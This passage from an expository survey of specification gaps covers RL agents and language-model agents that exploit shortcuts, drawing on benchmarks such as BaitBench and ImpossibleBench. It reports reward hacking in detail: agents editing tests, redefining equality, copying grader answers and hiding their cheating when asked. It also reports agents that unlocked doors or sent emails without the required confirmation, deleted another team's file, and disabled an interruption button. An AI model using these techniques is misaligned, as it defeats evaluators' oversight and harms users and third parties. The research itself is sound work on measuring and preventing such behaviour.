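In FrozenLake, 44 of the 50 policies trained with the all-or-nothing reward were more vacuous than comparable ones, with an average excess of 0.237. Shaping had the opposite effect (−0.165), and the game's own reward made no clear difference. These figures are relative, so they don't show what share of policies avoided "act". In the taxi game, every learned policy took the vacuous route, but five runs per reward are too few to establish that no alternative exists in that environment. For the office robot, each of the two orders went unused in about half of the runs, which is harmless because a robot that fetches the coffee first doesn't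 need the clause about fetching the mail first.

Avoiding "act" is not a fault either, and a cautious designer might prefer it. But it becomes a problem if something pushes the agent onto that square after deployment, because the agent has passed every test without ever performing a reset. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger to occur. A train whose doors must open in a fire needs the same kind of test, because a thousand successful journeys without a fire are no evidence that it follows that rule.

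The experiment with the interruption button comes closer to an omission. A supervisor can interrupt the agent on its way to the goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the interruption. The task reward contains no penalty for pressing the button, and 47 of 50 policies trained on it did so. When the reward came from a formula that includes G ¬button_pressed, none of the policies pressed it, with or without shaping. They satisfied the formula in only half of their runs, but no policy can do better in this environment. The gap was in the reward and not in a formula, but the agent's situation is the same, because nothing in its criterion forbids pressing the button and doing so raises its expected reward.

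### Removing a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, training a new agent and comparing it with the original can be an invalid test of whether the clause matters. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one, and the reward depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula. If a policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weak one with certainty, so it is optimal under both. Any difference between the two agents may then come from which of several equally good policies each happened to learn. The result also holds for the kind of reward shaping Bacchiani used, because that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal.

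A train agent's formula might require the doors to stay shut on bridges. If an auditor deletes that rule and retrains the agent, a policy that keeps the doors shut there is still optimal, provided the rest of the formula allows it. The retrained agent may therefore keep them shut, but this would not show that the rule was unnecessary.

The proof assumes that the strong formula can be satisfied with certainty, which is not true for the interruption button, where the best policy satisfies it only half the time. Without the clause about the button, only F goal remains, and an agent that presses the button to disable the interruption can presumably reach the goal every time. Even a reward given only for satisfying F goal would therefore favour pressing the button.

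Many clauses fail simpler checks before the theorem becomes relevant. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications: 149 formulas from the DeepLTL project and 24 tasks written as *reward machines*, automata that assign rewards. Of the 4,526 parts that one could weaken, only 631 (14 per cent) passed a screen based on the formulas alone. In 3,482 cases, weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another, so one could not tell which part mattered by retraining an agent.

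A better-designed experiment did detect an influence. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents with a formula that requires visiting "act" and 50 with one that forbids it. No policy can satisfy both, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every agent learned its assigned objective, and the two groups visited clearly different squares.

Bacchiani's grids are small enough to compute the best policy exactly, which makes the measurements unusually reliable, but it isn't clear how often large neural networks would take a vacuous route. The finding that the reward scheme affects vacuity also comes from FrozenLake alone, although it persisted when the size of the reward and the learning algorithm were changed.

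### Meeting a goal as slowly as the formula allows

Some policies use a clause but satisfy it in a useless way. The formula for the coffee robot sets no deadline, so any policy that keeps a small chance of every move will almost surely keep returning to both rooms forever. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method returns may take exponential time to complete a single loop.

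The delay can even be optimal. In another of their examples, the agent must keep returning to a certain state, but moving back and forth between two other states has a cost of only 4 per step. Choosing uniformly among the permitted moves satisfies the formula at an average cost of 5, while staying with the two lower-cost states forever violates it. If the agent instead leaves them with a tiny probability at each step, it satisfies the formula with probability 1, and its average cost can be made as close to 4 as desired. Voloshin and colleagues call this preferable to the uniform policy, and by their criterion it is. But the smaller the probability, the longer the agent stays away from the required state. An author who wanted regular visits has left out a requirement, and minimising the cost makes the visits rarer.

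They suggest adding a time limit to the formula or a penalty that favours quick returns. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers a third option, a shield that pushes a trained policy towards its "eventually" goals with adjustable strength. An operator could increase the strength when a robot's battery is low and it needs to reach its charger. The method requires knowing which states can follow which, and somebody still has to decide what counts as urgent. For a fire alarm, a deadline in the formula is safer than an adjustable shield.

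### Shields repaired after an assumption fails

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, try to repair a shield while it is running. Their first test is a mine pump with two rules:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must run when the water is high, and must stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. No controller can obey both rules if the two conditions occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where this assumption held, then tested them in one where high water and methane did occur together.

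When their software observes a violated assumption, it weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If no controller can then keep all the rules, it weakens some of those too and builds a new shield. For the mine, it changed the first rule to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The second test was Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen. During testing, the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 of 64 units.

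| Task and controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine: agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Mine: agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Mine: agent with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Mine: repaired controller without learning | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Seaquest: agent without a shield | 19% | 0% | 0 |
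| Seaquest: agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest: agent with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |
| Seaquest: agent with a shield repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 76 |

Success in the mine means obeying the methane rule and the weakened water rule. In Seaquest it means never running out of oxygen.

The fixed shield in the mine shows most clearly how a trained agent behaves in a gap. When high water and methane coincided, this shield let the agent choose, and every test run broke the methane rule. The reward penalized electricity use, switching the pump and high water, but not running the pump when methane was present. Georgescu and colleagues infer that pumping was the most rewarding choice. The shield had also forced the agent to pump at high water throughout training, which may have contributed to this behavior.

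The repairs worked well on the tests, but they could not have added a missing prohibition. Georgescu and colleagues prove that every run that satisfied the old rules also satisfies the repaired ones. A repaired shield may block more actions, but only to enforce rules that somebody had already written. This happens in Seaquest, where faster oxygen loss makes some depths too dangerous.

Logic alone doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Allowing the pump to run in methane would also have resolved the conflict in the mine, but Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because they considered an explosion the greater danger. In Seaquest, the repair dropped the obligation to rescue divers at the two deepest of four levels, so the agent could have abandoned those divers and still achieved its 100 per cent success rate.

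Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, look for repairs that preserve more of the original rules. Their introductory example is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared connection. It must never grant access while it is locked, and the specification assumes that it never is locked. An earlier method repaired a violation by dropping both the assumption and the rule. They propose assuming instead that whenever the arbiter grants access, it is unlocked, and count this as preserving every rule:

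G((grant₁ ∨ grant₂) → unlocked)

But this assumption is logically equivalent to the rule it is supposed to save, which forbids granting access while locked. An arbiter that breaks the rule also makes the assumption false, so it still satisfies the specification. The same weakness lets synthesised controllers succeed by falsifying their assumptions. The other proposed assumption, that the arbiter always eventually becomes unlocked again, is much better because the arbiter can wait and still has to obey the rule.

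### When a learner finds a gap

These experiments suggest that an agent exploits a gap in its specification if it can reach the gap, is rewarded for its behaviour there, and encounters that behaviour during training, though each condition has complications.

*Reachability* depends on where the agent is used. High water and methane never coincided in the training mine, so training there could not have exposed the conflict, and the agent met it only after the environment changed. A shield can also prevent, by accident, a hazard that the specification omits. For example, if the shield keeps a train off a line for some other reason, the train's doors can't open on that line's bridge.

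*Reward* includes every bonus and penalty the agent receives. If the agent is rewarded only for satisfying a formula that some policy can satisfy with certainty, entering a gap brings no advantage, and a policy that obeys the missing rule remains optimal. The incentive to enter a gap usually comes from something else, such as time, electricity or the task's own reward, as with the interruption button. But agents can favour a gap even when it brings no extra reward. The two FrozenLake routes were equally rewarding, and agents with the all-or-nothing reward still leaned towards the one that made the clause irrelevant.

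*Sampling* depends on how long and how unusual the route into the gap is. As an illustration, not a measurement, suppose an agent has four actions, chooses among them uniformly at random, and can enter a gap only through one exact sequence of k actions. With one attempt per episode, the chance of finding it at least once in N episodes is

1 − (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

| Length of the sequence | Chance within 100,000 episodes |
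|---|---|
| 5 actions | Almost 100% |
| 8 actions | 78% |
| 10 actions | 9% |
| 12 actions | 0.6% |

Real agents differ from this one, mostly in ways that make gaps easier to find. Several sequences may lead to the same gap, and an agent stops choosing uniformly once it has learned something. Intermediate rewards matter most. In Bacchiani's grid with ordered colours, none of 28 agents with the all-or-nothing reward found a satisfying policy, in checks of up to two million episodes. With shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, all 28 found one within 3,000 episodes. The solution there was the intended one, but an unintended one with intermediate rewards would be just as easy to find. A policy can also apply a learned habit in a gap it has never visited, as the mine agent apparently did when it pumped in methane.

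An auditor who trains an agent and sees no exploit has therefore learned little about gaps that take many actions to reach. In the illustration, a single training run misses the ten-action gap 91 per cent of the time. Thirty independent runs find it with a probability of 94 per cent, but they require three million episodes. If someone already suspects a gap, starting episodes close to it takes far less training. Agents built on language models don't begin with uniform guesses, because the models were trained on text about similar tasks and their shortcuts, so these odds are a poor guide to how often such agents find a gap.

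## Experiments with language-model agents and planted shortcuts

A language-model agent may find a gap within minutes that random exploration would miss. Researchers measure how often such agents use a gap by planting one, or choosing a task with a known gap, and recording what the agent does.

These experiments use software tests and scores as criteria instead of temporal-logic formulas. As with a formal specification that omits a hazard, software checks the criterion mechanically, and the criterion accepts behaviour that its authors would reject. However, a shortcut in a test usually makes a measurement invalid without injuring anyone. The written instructions also often forbid a shortcut that the score allows, whereas nothing forbids an omitted hazard, so much of what these experiments count is disobedience as well as gaming.

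### A shortcut in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave tables of numbers to agents based on seven language models and asked the agents to write programs that predict one column from the others. The agents could score their programs on a public test set. The experimenters also kept a hidden test set, on which the planted shortcut doesn't work.

In one task, each row comes from an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

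y = β·x + b + noise

Here x is the row's 50 other numbers, β is a set of weights that a program can learn, and b is an offset specific to the entity, which a program cannot infer from x. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate b by averaging the entity's training values. The hidden test contains only new entities, so a program has no training values to average. In another task, the training data contain near-copies of the public test rows. In the remaining task, the answers are coin flips, so a program can reliably beat 50 per cent only by fitting the public answers.

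Two language models judged the runs, using the hidden-test results as part of the evidence, and 57.1 per cent of their verdicts were "reward hacking". Across the agents, the rate ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among its other runs, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

The term "reward hacking" is broad here, because the judges also had to count programs that ended up using the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. In half of the runs, the instructions did not forbid averaging by entity. They asked for the lowest possible error and banned only the use of the public test's answers, which this shortcut doesn't need. A sample log in the instructions also listed "target mean by group" as an experiment. These runs come closest to an omission, because the agents pursued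 the stated goal by a route that no rule excluded. The reward-hacking rate in these runs was 60.2 per cent.

In the other half, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, and the rate of shortcut use was 54.0 per cent, a reduction of 6.2 points. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. Four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the shortcuts 8.3 points more often. Adding a missing rule to a prompt may therefore help little. A shield that enforced the rule would block the action however the agent interpreted the wording.

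Prasad and colleagues also ran a few trials on PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model to do well on a test. The agent cheated in four of five runs when they removed four specific prohibitions, including one against training on the test questions, and in none of four runs with the prohibitions in place. The runs differed in length and in which model the agent trained, so they are only weak evidence that specific prohibitions work better than a general warning.

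### A task with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions, for example by requiring the result 3 where the description implies 2. The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, which makes cheating unusually easy to count.

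GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks that involved repairing real software projects and had a single wrong expected value in the tests. On small programming puzzles altered in the same way, it passed 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. A few programs counted how often the test had called them and returned different outputs for the same input.

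In another version of the repair tasks, the tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of these tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent. When the agents could end the run by flagging the task for a human, the rates fell to 9 and 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, provides a simple model that helps to explain why stopping matters. At each attempt, an agent finishes properly with probability s, stops safely with probability g, or oversteps its limits with probability e. Otherwise it tries again. With h = s + g + e, the probability that it oversteps within K attempts is

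(e/h) · (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

On an impossible task, the chance of success at each attempt, s, is 0. Suppose the chance of overstepping at each attempt, e, is 0.1 and the agent has ten attempts. If it cannot stop early, it has a 65 per cent chance of overstepping. If it also has a 0.3 chance of stopping at each attempt, its overall chance of overstepping falls to 25 per cent, even though e is unchanged.

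Bouke points out that Zhong and colleagues did not record stopping as a separate outcome, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from agents that used the option to stop. Of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome.

Formal specifications can also leave an agent with no permitted action, as the mine pump's rules did when high water and methane coincided. If the specification defines a safe way to give up, the agent still has a permitted action.

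### Why the rates differ so much

Most real tasks have an honest solution. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on such tasks. Thaman says the shortcuts came from copying the usual layout of agent tests and were not planted. One task, extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found a file that held the answers for the grading program, and copied them in two steps. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

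*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games and planted shortcuts in it, such as a file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code, or an opponent's private instructions. A program detects when an agent uses a shortcut, so the count does not depend on a judge. The 12 models used the shortcuts at average rates of 8.5 to 28.5 per cent.

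The widest range comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models, with rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This resembles an omitted hazard more closely than a doctored test does, because another team bears the loss. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check what counts as cheating.

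Four models appear in both BaitBench and the text games, and their rates show how little a single figure reveals about a model:

| Model | BaitBench | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring rules. In BaitBench's coin-flip task, agents often read the forbidden answers, but the judges counted a run as reward hacking only if the submitted program depended on those answers or did much worse on the hidden test. They counted 16.3 per cent of these runs. Roth and colleagues count an agent as soon as it opens the solution file, though they acknowledge that it may have done so out of curiosity.

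Agents take shortcuts more often when tasks are harder to complete honestly. Thaman built versions of tasks that took more work to complete honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. When Thaman chained tasks together, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first where agents could not check their own work. Roth and colleagues also found more shortcut use when they allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. In BaitBench, more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, and shortcut use fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, although this did not hold for the entity task.

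Training also affects how often models exploit shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6 and 13.9 per cent respectively. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because the two training processes also differ in other ways. Thaman's smaller figures deserve caution, because each model had ten instances of six steps in each group of tasks, so a single exploit would come to more than 1 per cent, yet some published rates for a single group are as low as 0.3 per cent. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

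Promises and threats in the prompt had little effect on cheating in the text games, though Claude and Gemini used shortcuts less when the prompt threatened to replace a losing model. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent. The rewards an agent received in training may affect cheating more than any incentive in the prompt, which would fit the DeepSeek comparison.

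Changing the environment worked better than changing the prompt in most of these experiments. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files, protected the grading code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while success on the tasks barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 per cent). Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests, but agents then solved fewer of the possible tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but stopped only the agents that cheated by editing them. In one exception, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent on the small puzzles with contradictory tests.

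### Finding a gap and choosing to use it

An agent uses a shortcut only if it finds the shortcut and then takes it:

P(use) = P(find) · P(use | find)

A low rate can come from either factor, and the Wordle experiments show why the difference matters. Roth and colleagues let five models play ten games in a row, with the secret word in a file. Three models opened the file in some runs, often only after several games, and after opening it once, they almost always did so again. The other two, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

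Another experiment varied how well the file was hidden from those two models. Both opened it in every run when the prompt gave its location, but they never listed the contents of their own folder when that was the only way to find it. Their earlier clean record therefore came from not looking for the file. This result rules out the conclusion that they avoid such shortcuts on principle, but it does not establish that they would cheat against a clear prohibition, because naming the file in the prompt could imply permission to read it.

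Many agents that find a shortcut also describe it in their own records. Prasad and colleagues had another language model look for signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs in at least 88 per cent of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in about a third of its runs but submitted the program anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never questioned it and mostly presented it as a successful strategy. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Explaining the gap to these agents would probably not help, since they had already written about it.

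Good behaviour can also be accidental. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid games called AI Safety Gridworlds into text. Each game has a visible reward, and some also have a hidden score for what the designers want. In one game, the agent should not avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden score, but only because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it.

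The prompts in these games do not state the goal, so the results for agents without further training reflect both gaming and guesses about the goal. In a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training scored higher on the hidden measure than on the visible reward, the opposite of what gaming would produce. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

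Çağatan and Zhao got a clearer result by training smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. The models did badly on both measures at first, but in the boat race they learned to move back and forth over one arrow. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50. The shortcut was easier to find than the intended behaviour, and the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward. In another game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

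### Safety rules that fail on ordinary requests

An agent can also end up in a gap that nobody is trying to exploit. Li, Wen and colleagues (*No Attack Required*, 2026) studied *agent skills*, packages of written instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task such as managing email. Many contain safety rules in English, such as asking the user before unlocking a door. From 13,433 skills on a public marketplace, Li and colleagues selected 402 that had explicit safety rules and could do damage.

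Their software, SEFZ, turns each rule into a forbidden pattern in the record of a run. For the door rule, the pattern is a path from the user's request to the unlocking with no confirmation on the way. This comes closer to temporal logic than the scores above. For a single request, the rule is roughly

(¬unlock U confirmed) ∨ G ¬unlock

SEFZ then has a language model write plausible requests, runs the agent on them in an isolated copy of the system, and gives partial credit for near misses. For example, a run in which the door opens after a confirmation scores two thirds. SEFZ uses these scores to choose how to vary the next request.

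It found violations in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9 per cent). In one smart-home skill, the request "Unlock the front door" opened the lock without any confirmation. The confirmation script required a typed answer at a terminal, but counted the lack of a terminal as consent. The skill also had a general-purpose command that skipped the check, and the agent used that command. In another skill, the agent asked for confirmation before sending an email, was refused, and sent it anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the text.

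The 29.9 per cent is the share of skills that failed at least once under a deliberate search, not the share of requests that go wrong. Some of the "ordinary" requests are rather pushy, such as "Fire alarm! Delete Draft v2 NOW!" Because SEFZ merges the records of three runs, it could also report a path that no single run followed. Still, Li and colleagues found previously unknown, security-relevant violations in 26 skills already in use, and maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of them when the paper appeared.

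Several of the causes are familiar from formal specifications. Some rules contradicted each other, and others used words such as "confirm" without defining them. Some covered only part of the danger. For example, one skill required confirmation before adding a remote computer to a list but not before removing one. Even an agent that follows the rules exactly will run into this kind of omission. Reading the rules was a poor way to find such faults. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, a language model had rated every safety rule as well written.

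SEFZ mostly looks for violations of rules that somebody wrote. It adds a few universal rules about passwords, deletion and running commands on other computers, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when any other rule is missing.

### Agents as auditors

If agents find gaps this readily, an auditor could use them to search a specification for omissions. A run that satisfies every formula and ends in harm proves that the specification has a gap, regardless of why the agent acted as it did, and anyone can replay the run.

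Somebody still has to recognise the harm. The experimenters could do so automatically because they had a second criterion, such as a hidden test set or a planted file, which an auditor looking for an unknown hazard lacks. A simulated train could open its doors above the river in a thousand runs, and every run would count as a success if the simulation didn't include the river and nobody watched.

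A run with no detected exploit is much weaker evidence than a run with one. The agent may not have looked for a gap, or may have found one and declined to use it. The software that checks the records may also have missed an exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, had people verify each case of cheating that its software found in older agent evaluations, but still warns that some cases may have been missed.

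Even many clean runs cannot show that a specification has no gap. After n runs in which an agent does not exploit a gap, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3/n of runs under the same conditions. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 each played 150 runs of Wordle with the solution file present, but were not told where it was. Neither model opened the file, which puts the rate of use for each below about 2 per cent, although the gap was there in every run.

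The strength of the search greatly affects how many violations it finds. On a sample of 50 skills, SEFZ, which has a language model write the requests, found violations in 17. A version that filled in fixed templates instead found them in 8, so it missed at least 9 faulty skills.

An auditor should therefore tell the agent to look for harmful runs that the specification allows, as in the lean-zip audit, where an agent was set to attack the software. The benchmarks above don't measure how well agents do this, because they record whether agents use a shortcut unasked. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortcut rate of 0.8 per cent makes it attractive as a worker but doesn't show how good an auditor it would be.

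The auditor should also rely on records of what the agent did, not on the agent's account of it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

An auditor can test a search agent by deleting rules from the specification and checking whether the agent exposes the gaps, much as one could test a language model by deleting a hazard from an expert analysis. If the agent exposes only three of ten deleted rules, its failure to find anything in the full specification is very weak evidence that no rules are missing. If it exposes all ten, the auditor has good reason to trust it on similar gaps, but less reason to trust it on hazards unlike any in the specification.
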